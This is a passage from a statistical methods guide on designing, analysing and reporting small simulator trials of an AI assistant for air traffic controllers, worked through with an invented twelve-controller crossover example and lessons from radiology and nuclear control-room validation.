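The formula leaves out practice, fatigue, dropouts and the 100 per cent limit on scores. Planners can include all of these by simulating the trial many times on a computer, analysing the simulated data as if they were real, and counting how often the trial gives a useful answer. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) set out this procedure for research on language software in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and found that typical studies with human raters were too small to detect small differences between systems.

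1. Choose the analysis. The planners start from the test they will run on the real data, because it determines what the simulated data have to contain. Here it might be the difference between assisted and unassisted sessions, averaged within each order of conditions.

2. Write down the assumptions. These could be 70 per cent correct without the assistant, an average gain of 8 points, and standard deviations of 10 points for gains between controllers and 15 between scenarios. The planners also need values for differences in ability, difficulty and daily form, for improvement with practice, and for any carryover.

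3. Create one imaginary trial. The program draws twelve controllers and sixteen scenarios at random and assigns them as in the real crossover. Suppose one controller is 5 points better than average and one scenario is 10 points harder. The chance of a correct unassisted decision is then 65 per cent. If this controller gains 4 points more than average from the assistant and this scenario 15 points less, the assistant changes the chance by 8 + 4 − 15 = −3 points, to 62 per cent. The program tosses a coin weighted in this way for each of the 192 decisions. (Programmers usually do the sums in log-odds, which keeps every probability between 0 and 100 per cent.)

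4. Analyse the imaginary trial with the chosen test, and save the estimate, the confidence interval and the *p*-value.

5. Repeat this a few thousand times. Power is the share of imaginary trials with a significant result in the right direction. With 2,000 repetitions, a power of 80 per cent is accurate to within about 2 points. The planners should also record the typical width of the interval and how much the significant estimates exaggerate.

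6. Change the assumptions and the design. They can add controllers, scenarios or sessions, remove a controller halfway through, or double the variation between scenarios, and see which plan still works.

Two checks will catch most programming mistakes in the simulation. If the average gain is set to zero, about 5 per cent of the simulated trials should be significant. If the assistant helps equally in every scenario and the true gain is 21 points, power should be a little over 80 per cent, because decisions vary less when controllers are right nine times in ten. A test that treats all 192 decisions as independent will often fail the first check when gains vary between controllers and scenarios, so it is best to run that check before collecting real data.

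The hardest part is choosing the values in the second step. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of values instead of seeking the correct one. Cole, Abitante and colleagues (2025) focus on values that strongly affect power but don't interest researchers in themselves, and argue that accounting for them can raise power, often without a larger sample. In the invented trial, the variation between scenarios is one of these values. Wang and colleagues' tool, also called Argus, lets researchers adjust fatigue and practice with sliders and see the effect on power, which helps people who find standardised effect sizes hard to picture.

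If simulation shows that no feasible plan can detect the gain the centre cares about, the planners can still make the trial more precise without adding controllers. Right-or-wrong marks are coarse, with a standard deviation of over 40 points per decision. If graders could score each decision out of 100 with a standard deviation of 20 points, and true gains on that scale still varied by 10, the standard error would drop from about 7 points to about 4. The centre would then have to reset the smallest effect that matters, because a point on the new scale would not mean one more correct decision in a hundred. The planners could also restrict the trial to one kind of conflict or to experienced controllers, which would reduce variation but limit the findings to those conflicts or controllers.

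A team with only twelve controllers could recruit more at a second centre, or agree with other centres to use the same scoring rules so that somebody can combine the results later. If neither is possible, it's better to use the twelve controllers to find faults in the display than to run a comparison that is unlikely to give a clear result.

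## Analysing and reporting the results

Suppose the twelve controllers in the invented trial get 67 of 96 decisions right without the assistant and 75 of 96 with it. Reasonable methods of analysis can give different answers, so the analysts should choose one before the first session.

### Treating decisions as if they were people

The most common mistake is to analyse the 192 decisions as though 192 different people had made them. The rough interval given earlier for the invented trial, from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21, is about a fifth too narrow because of this mistake. Analysing the results by controller gives an interval from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 24.

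The mistake distorts the results only modestly here because each controller makes just eight decisions in each condition, so chance in single decisions outweighs the differences between controllers. The distortion grows with the number of decisions. With 80 decisions per condition, and true gains that vary between controllers by 10 points, the mistaken interval would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate and the correct one about 8. If the assistant made no difference on average, the mistaken analysis would give a significant result in about 27 per cent of trials instead of 5 per cent.

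Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an extreme example in which a researcher measures two rats ten times each. The rats come from a population with a true average of 50. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95 per cent interval from 33 to 40, which excludes the true average. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval from −46 to 119, which is too wide to be useful but correctly reflects how uncertain an estimate from two rats is. Lazic found pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating such repeated measurements as independent, in 12 per cent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 per cent. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication*, write that in some fields more than half of published experiments contain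 it.

A crossover does not remove the problem. In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated experiments that measure the same animals or cells in both conditions. When the treatment had no effect on average but helped some and harmed others, ignoring that variation produced false positives in roughly 20 to 50 per cent of experiments. Pooling everyone's decisions can also hide a real effect when people differ greatly in ability but all benefit equally, because it adds the differences in ability to the noise. Comparing each person's decisions with and without the AI would remove those differences.

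### Analysing each controller's difference

The simplest sound method is to calculate the difference between each controller's assisted and unassisted scores, then analyse the twelve differences. The next table gives invented results for each controller, which add up to the trial's totals.

| Controller (invented trial) | Assistant used in | Correct without, of 8 | Correct with, of 8 | Difference |
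|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Second session | 3 | 7 | +4 |
| 2 | Second session | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 3 | Second session | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 4 | Second session | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 5 | Second session | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | Second session | 7 | 5 | −2 |
| 7 | First session | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| 8 | First session | 5 | 7 | +2 |
| 9 | First session | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 10 | First session | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 11 | First session | 6 | 5 | −1 |
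| 12 | First session | 7 | 5 | −2 |

The differences average two-thirds of a decision out of eight, or 8.3 percentage points, and their standard deviation is 24.0 points. The 95 per cent interval is

8.3 ± 2.20 × 24.0 / √12 = 8.3 ± 15.3,

or about −7 to +24. The multiplier is 2.20 instead of the usual 1.96 because the analysts have to estimate the standard deviation from only twelve differences. The *p*-value is about 0.26.

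The order of the sessions barely affects the result here. Controllers who used the assistant second gained 12.5 points on average and those who used it first gained 4.2, which suggests a small practice effect. Averaging the gains within each order and then combining the two averages gives the same 8.3 points, with an interval from −8 to +24.

These results make an average loss of more than about 7 points implausible, but only for traffic like that in the sixteen scenarios and only if a quarter of the advice is wrong. They show neither that the assistant improves decisions nor that it makes no difference. If the assistant's benefit varies between scenarios by 15 points, as the planners feared, the interval for this kind of traffic in general is roughly −9 to +26 points.

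When the advice was wrong, correct decisions fell by 25 percentage points. If the differences vary between controllers as much as the planners assumed, the interval is about −56 to +6, so the trial hasn't established that wrong advice does harm. But reporting "no significant effect of wrong advice" would badly mislead the centre, because the data are also compatible with controllers losing more than half of their correct decisions.

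On the same assumptions, the 19-point gain with right advice has an interval of about 4 to 35 points, so it is fairly well supported. The analysts can also compare the two effects directly. The assistant's effect was 44 points worse with wrong advice than with right advice, with an interval of roughly 10 to 80 points. This comparison is better evidence that the content of the advice influenced controllers than the fact that one effect is significant and the other isn't.

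In the table, the two controllers with the lowest unassisted scores gained the most, and all three who got seven right unassisted did worse with the assistant. Some of this pattern would appear even if the assistant helped everybody equally, because an unlucky unassisted session lowers a controller's starting score and raises the apparent gain by the same amount. To find out whether weaker controllers benefit most, the analysts need a separate measure of ability, such as a training assessment from before the trial.

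### Mixed models

A mixed model analyses the individual decisions but allows for the fact that they come from particular people and scenarios. For the invented trial it could take this form:

log-odds of a correct decision = baseline + assistant + session order + controller + controller's own response to the assistant + scenario + scenario's own response to the assistant.

The model estimates one value each for the baseline, the assistant and the session order. It treats the controllers and scenarios as samples from larger groups and estimates how much each of the last four terms varies. If the model leaves out differences in how controllers respond to the assistant, it again produces the false positives that Aarts and colleagues found, even when it allows for differences in their ability.

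Mixed models are most useful when controllers have made different numbers of decisions, when a simulator fault has spoiled a scenario, or when the centre wants one interval that allows for both new controllers and new traffic. Aarts and colleagues generally prefer them to analysing averages, which discards information. In their simulations, a paired test on averages kept the correct rate of false positives but had somewhat less power with only ten clusters (groups of related measurements, such as one controller's decisions). They recommend at least ten clusters with five observations per condition to estimate the average effect, and at least 30 to estimate how much the effect varies.

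The invented trial meets only the lower standard. Its twelve differences have a standard deviation of 24 points, and chance alone would produce one of about 22. The model would therefore estimate a standard deviation of about 10 points for the true gains. If the differences had had a standard deviation of 21 points, the model would have estimated no variation in true gains and produced an interval almost as narrow as the mistaken one.

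Small trials also need a correction for the uncertainty in these estimates. The Satterthwaite method multiplies the standard error by a larger number when there are few clusters, and the Kenward–Roger method also enlarges the standard error itself. *Inference for the treatment effect in staircase designs with continuous outcomes* reports simulations of trials that introduce a treatment to different groups in steps. With only four clusters, both corrections improved the intervals, but in one of the models the intervals still captured the true effect less than 95 per cent of the time. For some designs with ten or fewer clusters, the Kenward–Roger method overcorrected so much that it almost eliminated false positives but also removed much of the power.

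The usual likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without an effect of the assistant, is riskier. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* found that it gave too many false positives even with 40 clusters of 50 observations, once the correlation within clusters exceeded 0.1. Those trials gave each cluster only one treatment, so the figures don't transfer directly to a crossover. Analysts can check their own model's false-positive rate by running the planners' simulation with the average gain set to zero.

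Analysts should also convert the result back into percentage points. In the invented trial, the odds of a correct decision were 1.55 times as high with the assistant as without it. Some readers will take that to mean 55 per cent more correct decisions, but the number of correct decisions rose by 12 per cent, from 67 to 75.

### Randomisation tests

A randomisation test calculates how often a result at least as large would appear if the assistant made no difference. In that case, each controller's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. The analysts therefore recalculate the average for all 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations of signs for the twelve differences. An average gain or loss of at least 8.3 points appears in 1,304 of them, so *p* is 0.32.

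This is higher than the 0.26 from the paired analysis, partly because the scores are whole numbers and many combinations tie with the observed result. The test doesn't require the differences to follow a bell curve, which is an advantage with scores out of eight, but it assumes that gains and losses of the same size are equally likely if the assistant has no effect.

The test also has a strict lower limit on the *p*-value. Each of five controllers can get better or worse, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If all five improve, the result is exactly as extreme as its mirror image, in which all five get worse, so the smallest possible two-sided *p* is 2/32, or 0.063. A two-sided test on five controllers can therefore never be significant at the 5 per cent level. With six, the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. A one-sided test on five controllers can reach 1/32, but the analysts have to choose it before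 they see the direction of the results.

Cai, Canay and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, explain how to use such tests with as few as five clusters, which fits this limit if the analysts accept a 10 per cent error rate. *Panel Data with Unknown Clusters* (2021) describes the procedure for more complicated analyses. The analysts estimate the effect separately in each cluster, subtract the value they want to test, and flip the signs of what remains. They repeat this for many values, and those that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval. Cai and colleagues prove that this interval has no gaps.

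For the invented trial, a stricter version of the test uses only the assignments that the planners' lottery could have produced. Each controller worked through the scenario sets in one order, and nobody knows how they would have scored in the other, so the analysts keep the order fixed and change only which session had the assistant. Because the planners balanced the assignment within each band of experience, 64 patterns remain, and the smallest possible *p* is again 0.031. Planners who add more balancing rules should check that enough patterns remain for a test.

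### Methods from radiology

Radiology researchers have long worked with few experts and many cases. According to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a typical study has 4 to 10 radiologists, who each rate 25 to 100 images with disease and a similar number without. Researchers use the area under the ROC curve to compare types of image, or reading with and without AI. This area is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen diseased case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one.

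*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out the widely used Obuchowski–Rockette model:

θ*ᵢⱼ* = μ + τ*ᵢ* + *Rⱼ* + (τ*R*)*ᵢⱼ* + ε*ᵢⱼ*.

Here θ*ᵢⱼ* is reader *j*'s score in condition *i*, μ is a constant, τ*ᵢ* is the effect of the condition, *Rⱼ* is the reader's general ability, and (τ*R*)*ᵢⱼ* is the reader's own response to the condition. The errors ε*ᵢⱼ* are correlated because everyone reads the same cases, so an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. The model allows one correlation for the same reader in different conditions, another for different readers in the same condition, and a third for different readers in different conditions. Analysts can estimate these correlations by leaving out one case at a time and seeing how the scores change. The conclusions then apply to other readers and other cases.

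*A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* used the related Dorfman–Berbaum–Metz method to compare cardiologists' readings with and without AI. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for its main analysis and mixed models for secondary analyses.

These methods suit trials in which operators can judge dozens of short recorded cases, such as scans or alarms, in both conditions. They suit the invented trial less well, because it has only sixteen scenarios and no controller sees the same one twice. If the centre wanted to test only whether the assistant helps controllers recognise conflicts, it could show each controller 100 still radar pictures and use a radiology method, but it would not learn how controllers resolve the conflicts.

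### Testing non-inferiority

The invented assistant passed a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin when we used the rough interval, which treated all decisions as independent. It fails that test with the correct interval, which includes losses of up to 7 points, but would still pass with a 10-point margin.

The result also depends on the error rate. A two-sided 95 per cent interval leaves 2.5 per cent at each end, so using only its lower limit amounts to a one-sided test with a 2.5 per cent error rate. A one-sided test at 5 per cent uses a multiplier of 1.80 instead of 2.20, which gives a lower limit of 8.3 − 1.80 × 6.9 = −4.1, a loss of about 4 points.

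| Rule (invented trial) | Largest loss not ruled out | 10-point margin | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval | 7 points | Pass | Fail |
| One-sided 5% test | 4 points | Pass | Pass |

An analyst who chose the rule after seeing the results could therefore report either outcome for the 5-point margin. The planners have to write down the margin and the error rate beforehand, with their reasons. The margin should depend on how many extra wrong decisions the work can tolerate. A 10-point margin means that the centre would tolerate up to ten more wrong decisions in every hundred. Few managers would accept that for decisions about aircraft about to collide.

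A small trial rarely passes a tight margin unless its results happen to favour the assistant. If the assistant made no difference in any scenario, a trial with eight decisions per condition would need nearly 200 controllers for an 80 per cent chance of passing a 5-point margin at the stricter error rate. A trial can also pass because its scenarios are too easy. If every controller solves every scenario with or without help, the two conditions will look equally safe, whatever the assistant's effect in difficult traffic.

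Decisions made with wrong advice need a separate test. The invented assistant would fail this test even with a margin of 50 points, because its interval extends to a loss of 56 points.

### Bayesian analysis

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the assistant helps, which a confidence interval does not. It needs a prior, a statement of how likely different effects seemed before the trial. It combines the prior with the data to produce an updated distribution, called the posterior.

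If both follow bell curves, the posterior average is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the trial's estimate. Each weight is one divided by the square of the standard deviation (or standard error). Suppose a hopeful manager expects a gain of 5 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The trial found 8.3 points with a standard error of 6.9. The updated estimate is

(5/10² + 8.3/6.9²) / (1/10² + 1/6.9²) ≈ 7 points.

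A sceptical manager expects no effect and thinks large ones unlikely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Invented trial | Hopeful prior | Sceptical prior |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of any benefit, before the trial | 69% | 50% |
| Probability of any benefit, after the trial | 90% | 76% |
| Updated estimate | +7 points | +3 points |
| 95% probability range | −4 to +18 | −5 to +11 |
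| Probability of a gain above 10 points | 31% | 4% |
| Probability of a loss above 5 points | 2% | 3% |

The two managers now agree that a loss of more than 5 points is unlikely, but they still disagree about whether the gain is large. If the centre would adopt the assistant only for a gain above 10 points, the decision depends more on the choice of prior than on the controllers' results in the simulator.

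Critics of Bayesian analysis object that the choice of prior can change the conclusion. *Bayes' Law in UX Research*, a guide from MeasuringU, a consultancy that studies how people use products, gives an example comparing two possible values for a task's true completion rate, 78 and 90 per cent. Changing only the prior moved the conclusion from favouring 78 to strongly favouring 90. The risk is greatest in small trials, because a dozen operators provide too little data to outweigh a strong prior.

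Analysts can reduce the influence of the prior by making it vague. In *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications*, Campos and Adorno (2024) had each participant complete a task with two versions of a virtual agent. One communicated only through means such as speech, sounds and text, and the other also used gaze and facial expressions. They analysed each person's difference in completion time and errors between the two versions, as in a paired analysis, with priors broad enough to have little influence. They also used a bell-shaped curve with thicker tails, so that one unusual participant would not dominate the result.

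Campos and Adorno describe a rule for judging results that uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of effects too small to matter. If the whole 95 per cent probability range lies inside the region, the analysts accept that there is no practical difference. If it lies entirely outside, they reject that idea. Otherwise they reach no decision, which prevents them from mistaking weak data for evidence of no effect. If the centre regarded anything between −3 and +3 points as negligible, the analysts would reach no decision about the invented trial under either prior.

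Earlier data can also provide the prior, which is useful when few operators are available. Suppose another centre had tested the same assistant and found a gain of 12 points, with a standard error of 7. Using that result without discounting it raises the probability of benefit in the invented trial to 98 per cent. But this gives the other centre's controllers about as much weight as those in the trial, and assumes that the assistant has the same effect in both places. If the analysts allow the true gains at the two centres to differ by a standard deviation of 10 points, the probability falls to 94 per cent. They should discount the earlier result further if other trials with less favourable results may have gone unpublished.

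Analysts should fix the priors before the trial, explain where each came from, and report the result under both a hopeful and a sceptical prior. They should also report the estimate and standard error from the data alone, so that readers can apply their own priors.

### Early looks, extra outcomes and missing sessions

The centre may want to see the results after six controllers and stop the trial if they look good. If the analysts test at the 5 per cent level after six controllers and again after twelve, the risk of a false positive rises to about 8 per cent, because a useless assistant could pass either test by chance. Testing at about 2.9 per cent each time brings the overall risk back to roughly 5 per cent. But a sign-flipping test on six controllers can't give a *p*-value below 3.1 per cent, so the first result could never meet the threshold for stopping. Trials that stop early for a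 good result also tend to overestimate the effect.

With so few controllers, it's better not to stop early for benefit. The planners can still allow one interim check for serious problems, such as a fault in the simulator or an assistant that controllers can't operate. Stopping only for problems doesn't increase the chance of wrongly claiming a benefit. Bayesian analysts can update their results after every controller, but if they stop as soon as the probability of benefit passes 95 per cent, they too will make false claims more often than if they had waited.

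Extra outcomes create a similar risk. With eight independent measures, each tested at 5 per cent, the probability that at least one looks significant by chance is 34 per cent. This is why the planners named one primary measure. If they want firm conclusions about three measures, they can use Holm's method. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 1.7 per cent, the next with 2.5 and the largest with 5, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold.

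No correction for multiple tests is necessary if the assistant has to pass every test before the centre adopts it, because extra tests make a wrong approval less likely. But they also make it harder for a good assistant to pass. With three independent tests that each have 80 per cent power, a good assistant would pass all three only about half the time. Analysts should not use a correction to dismiss signs of harm. If controllers answer fewer calls with the assistant, the centre should investigate even if the drop isn't significant after correction.

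Losing one controller matters more in a small trial than in a large one. If controller 12 in the table had missed the assisted session, the average gain would be 11 points instead of 8. Analysts could still include that controller's unassisted session in a mixed model, but they would have to assume that the reason for the absence was unrelated to how the controller would have performed. That may be reasonable if the controller was ill, but not if they left because the assistant was frustrating.

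The analysts can check how much the missing results matter by filling them in with the lowest and highest possible scores. The average gain would be 3 points if controller 12, whose assisted results are missing, had got none of the eight decisions right, and 11 points if they had got all eight right. The analysts should report this range and why the results are missing. Controllers who ignored the assistant or switched it off should stay in the assisted results, because some staff will do the same in real work.

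### What to publish

A report on only twelve controllers has room for everyone's result. A table like the one above, or a chart with a line joining each controller's two scores, shows whether one person produced most of the gain. Publishing individual results also helps later researchers combine trials. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled studies in which the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. None of the studies had published results for individual readers and cases, so the review's intervals are probably too narrow.

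Colleagues may recognise a controller from a few details, such as length of service and the date of a session. The researchers should therefore publish the scores without names, dates or exact length of service, and get the controllers' consent to this before the trial. They can share the results of each decision with other researchers under an agreement that protects the controllers' identities.

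The closest reporting guideline is DECIDE-AI (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*), developed with 151 experts from 18 countries. It covers small, early studies of AI in real patient care, so it doesn't formally apply to simulator trials or air traffic control, but most of its 27 items are still useful there. The next table adapts the most relevant ones to the invented trial.

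| DECIDE-AI topic | What the invented trial's report should include |
|---|---|
| Users | How the centre recruited the controllers, why there were twelve, their experience, and their training with the assistant |
| AI system | The version, what the assistant displayed, and any changes during the trial |
| Workflow | When advice appeared and how controllers reached their final decision |
| Use | How often controllers opened the advice, and whether they used it as intended |
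| Agreement | How often controllers departed from the advice or changed their minds, and why |
| Errors | How the researchers defined errors, how often they occurred, their causes and their possible consequences, with planted errors listed separately from real faults |
| Human factors | Workload, usability and how performance changed with practice |
| Analysis | The methods and subgroups chosen beforehand, and the main results |
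| Intended use | Whether the results support using the assistant for its stated purpose |
| Openness | Access to data and code, funding, and any role of the assistant's developer |

Vasey and colleagues treat a comparison group as optional because early studies are usually too small to show whether a system works and often have other aims. A trial meant to estimate an effect, like the invented one, needs a comparison group. Vasey and colleagues also accept that developers may change the system during an early study, though not during a comparative trial, if the report describes each change and what followed.

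The guideline has no items on users' trust or on how understandable the AI's output is, because the experts found no accepted way to measure either. Researchers who measured trust should therefore report which questions they asked. Under the guideline, researchers who did not measure something on the list, such as learning over time, should say so and explain why. Vasey and colleagues warn that following the checklist doesn't make a study sound. For example, researchers could complete every item and still analyse 192 decisions as if they came from 192 people.

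## What a small trial can establish about safety

Even a complete report of every controller's scores in the invented trial would not show the centre whether the assistant is safe. Calling an assistant "safe" can mean any of several claims, and the next table ranks four of them by the evidence they need.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What the invented trial provides |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can cause a particular problem | One clear case | A good chance of seeing common problems |
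| It helped these controllers in these scenarios | A fair comparison that rules out chance | An effect between −4 and +21 points |
| It would help similar controllers in similar traffic | A fair comparison with enough controllers and scenarios to represent the rest | An effect between −9 and +26 points |
| It will make accidents rarer | Many thousands of decisions, or a substitute known to predict accidents | Almost nothing |

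The twelve controllers scored higher with the assistant, but luck in individual decisions could explain the difference. The rough interval calculated at the start is good enough for a claim about only these controllers and scenarios, because differences between controllers' true gains matter only when the centre generalises to other controllers.

### Finding a problem

If one controller mistakes the assistant's suggested flight level for the aircraft's current level, the designers know that the display allows this mistake, whatever the other eleven controllers do. The size of the trial affects only how likely they are to see it. If a problem affects a share *p* of operators, the probability that it appears at least once among *N* of them is

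1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴺ*.

For a problem that affects one operator in ten, this gives 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent, with twelve operators.

| Share of operators affected | Seen among 5 | Seen among 12 | Seen among 15 | Seen among 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 97% | 99% | Over 99% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 79% | 96% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 54% | 79% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 14% | 26% |

Medical-device regulation relies on small trials. In its 2016 guidance on human factors testing, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, such as nurses and patients who use the same pump. The FDA treats these tests as mainly qualitative. Evaluators investigate why each serious error happened and whether a change to the device could prevent it, rather than estimate how often it would happen in hospitals.

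The percentages in the table hold only if every operator meets the situation that triggers the problem and somebody notices when it occurs. If observers notice only half the cases, the chance of detecting a problem that affects one controller in ten falls from 72 to 46 per cent in a trial of twelve. If the problem arises only when two sectors merge at night, and no scenario includes that, the trial cannot detect it.

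Finding no problem in a small trial is weak evidence that none exists. If none of twelve air traffic controllers misreads the flight level, the share of all controllers who would misread it could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### When nothing dangerous happens

Suppose that none of the 96 assisted decisions in the invented trial led to a loss of separation, meaning that no two aircraft came closer than the rules allow. If the true rate of such events is *p*, the probability of seeing none in *n* independent decisions is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

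upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If a trial records no dangerous events in 96 decisions, the upper bound on their rate is 3.1 per cent. The result is therefore compatible with a dangerous event in one out of every 32 decisions.

The true bound is higher, because decisions by the same controller resemble one another. If ρ is the correlation between two decisions by one controller, and each controller makes *m* of them, the decisions are worth roughly

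*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With eight decisions each and a mild correlation of 0.1, the 96 decisions are worth 96/1.7, or about 56, and the bound rises to about 5 per cent.

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent decisions with no events, or 375 assisted sessions. One event would raise the requirement to about 4,700 decisions. The same twelve controllers could never provide this evidence, however long they stayed in the simulator, because at a correlation of 0.1 each controller's decisions count as at most ten independent ones. All twelve controllers together therefore provide the equivalent of at most 120 independent decisions, and the upper bound on the rate never falls below about 2.5 per cent.

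Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would alarm most centres. If 50 controllers each resolved 20 conflicts a day, that rate would mean an average of one loss of separation a day.

Comparing two low rates takes far more data than putting a limit on one. To have 80 per cent power to show that an assistant halves a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 47,000 independent decisions with the assistant and as many without it. A simulator trial of ordinary size therefore cannot show directly that accidents will become rarer.

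### Near misses and safety margins

Because accidents are rare, researchers count more common events that come before them. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) ranks such events for aircraft in upper airspace. Mid-air collisions are at the top, followed by near collisions, imminent collisions and imminent losses of separation. At the bottom are conflicts that controllers expect and routinely resolve. Events near the bottom happen often enough to count in a simulator, but their number depends heavily on the traffic researchers write into the scenarios.

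Near misses are evidence about accidents only if accidents usually develop from them, researchers know roughly what proportion become accidents, and the assistant leaves that proportion much the same. The last condition is the hardest to check. Suppose controllers without an assistant have 10 losses of separation in every 10,000 conflicts, and 1 in 100 of those losses becomes a near collision. With an assistant they have only 5, but 1 in 20 becomes a near collision. Losses of separation have halved, but near collisions have risen from 0.1 to 0.25 per 10,000 conflicts.

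| Per 10,000 conflicts (invented figures) | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation | 10 | 5 |
| Share that become near collisions | 1% | 5% |
| Near collisions | 0.1 | 0.25 |

An assistant could halve losses of separation but make near collisions two and a half times as common. It might prevent the mild cases, which controllers usually notice in time anyway, while making controllers less likely to spot the conflicts it misses. Researchers should therefore record how close the aircraft came and whether a controller or luck kept them apart. Hunger and colleagues recorded how far each pair fell below the minimum separation and for how long.

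Measuring a safety margin, such as the closest distance between two aircraft, gives analysts information from every decision, including those that go well. But the average margin can improve even as breaches of the minimum become more common. Suppose the rules require 5 nautical miles, and unassisted controllers keep aircraft 8 miles apart on average, with a standard deviation of 1 mile. If the distances follow a bell curve, about 0.1 per cent fall below the minimum. If the assistant raises the average to 9 miles but the standard deviation to 2, about 2.3 per cent fall below it, roughly 17 times as many. Analysts should therefore examine the smallest margins as well as the average, although a small trial contains few of them.

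Hunger and colleagues distinguish two ways to judge safety from such measures. An absolute judgement compares the estimated risk with a fixed limit, which requires a mathematical model of how accidents happen and brings large uncertainties. A relative judgement compares the new arrangement with one already accepted as safe. It needs no accident model, but it shows only whether the new arrangement seems better or worse, not how many accidents to expect. The invented trial can support at most a relative judgement, and only if the scoring separates dangerous mistakes from harmless ones.

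### How nuclear regulators judge small tests

Nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades, because a plant has few crews and serious accidents are extremely rare. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997), written for the NRC, sets out four kinds of validity that reviewers need before they can infer from a test how a control room will perform in operation. The next table applies these to the invented trial.

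| Kind of validity | What must be sound | Weak point in the invented trial |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The people, equipment and procedures resemble those in operation | Scenarios stop soon after the decision, so controllers can't recover from mistakes |
| Performance representation | The measures capture the performance that matters | A needless turn and a near collision both count as one mistake |
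| Test design | Nothing except the assistant explains the difference | Learning may carry over between sessions |
| Statistical conclusion | The data support the conclusion | The interval includes a loss of 7 points |

Recruiting more controllers would strengthen only the trial's statistical conclusion. Even with a thousand, it would not show whether controllers could recover from a mistake a minute later.

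Specialists disagree about how much statistics can contribute when only a few crews take part. In 2015 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, held a workshop on how to reach "reasonable confidence" in control-room tests. One of the workshop's questions was whether inferential statistics, the methods that generalise from a sample, are meaningful for such tests at all. One workshop paper, published in NEA's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), considers structural equation modelling, which estimates how several measures depend on one another, as a possible alternative.

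The statistics support doubts about small trials. Reactor operators work as a crew, so a crew of four counts as one unit. If one crew passes every scenario, the share of crews that would fail could be as high as 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With three successful crews the bound is 63 per cent, and with five it is 45 per cent. No utility could defend a control room with those figures, but leaving them out adds no evidence about other crews. A utility that claims its other crews will cope has to base the claim on something else, such as their common training, earlier tests, or an analysis of why the tested crew succeeded.

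A workshop paper from Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering company, adds practical objections to relying on one large final test. A serious design fault found at the end of a plant's construction may be very hard to correct, and observers can't examine every screen and every crew member in the time available. Tecnatom therefore recommends examining individual parts earlier and using the final test to judge how the crew performs with the whole system.

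Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2018), in *Lessons Learned from Performing a Human Factors Engineering Validation*, describe a single-crew test that led to a recommendation. Two supervisors and two reactor operators at a US plant tried a new digital turbine control system. The researchers interviewed the crew, scored their performance, workload and awareness of the situation, and had experts watch for problems. They sorted the problems they found into three priority levels by possible consequences for safety, availability and people's work.

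The evaluators found no highest-priority problems, so they saw no reason to stop the installation, provided that the utility dealt satisfactorily with the middle-priority ones. They based this conclusion on the problems they found and on expert judgement, which was reasonable for a system that the plant doesn't classify as safety-related. The same reasoning would be much too weak for an assistant that advises on aircraft about to collide, because a trial with a single crew has a three-in-four chance of missing a dangerous problem that affects one crew in four.

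Braarud and colleagues also took care to have the test led by two people from a Norwegian research institute who had not worked on the design. The leaders drafted the scenarios and measures, took advice from people who knew the new system, and made the final decisions. With so few participants, conclusions depend heavily on expert judgement, so it matters more than usual whether the experts have a stake in the result.

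#### Several small tests instead of one

NEA's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) proposes a series of coordinated tests during development. Each test has its own aim, method and result, and provides part of the evidence that the finished system is fit for use. The series lets evaluators cover more scenarios than one test could, find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and improve their methods before the most important test.

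The NEA group concluded that evaluators should combine the conclusions of each stage, not the raw data. An early draft had proposed combining the data from all the stages, but expert reviewers doubted that this was technically sound. In the invented trial, if students found faults in an early display and the designers fixed them, adding the students' errors to the controllers' 192 decisions would mix two products and two kinds of user. The early test would still support the claim that people can find the assistant's reasons on the screen, so the crossover wouldn't need to test that again.

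Some experts also objected to treating the first months of operation as a stage of validation. They feared it would be unclear when a system had passed, and a regulator or utility has to decide at some point whether to switch it on. NEA kept the stage because the experts generally agreed that evaluating operating experience was achievable and could be useful. A centre can avoid the confusion by writing separate criteria for letting controllers use the assistant on live traffic and for withdrawing it afterwards.

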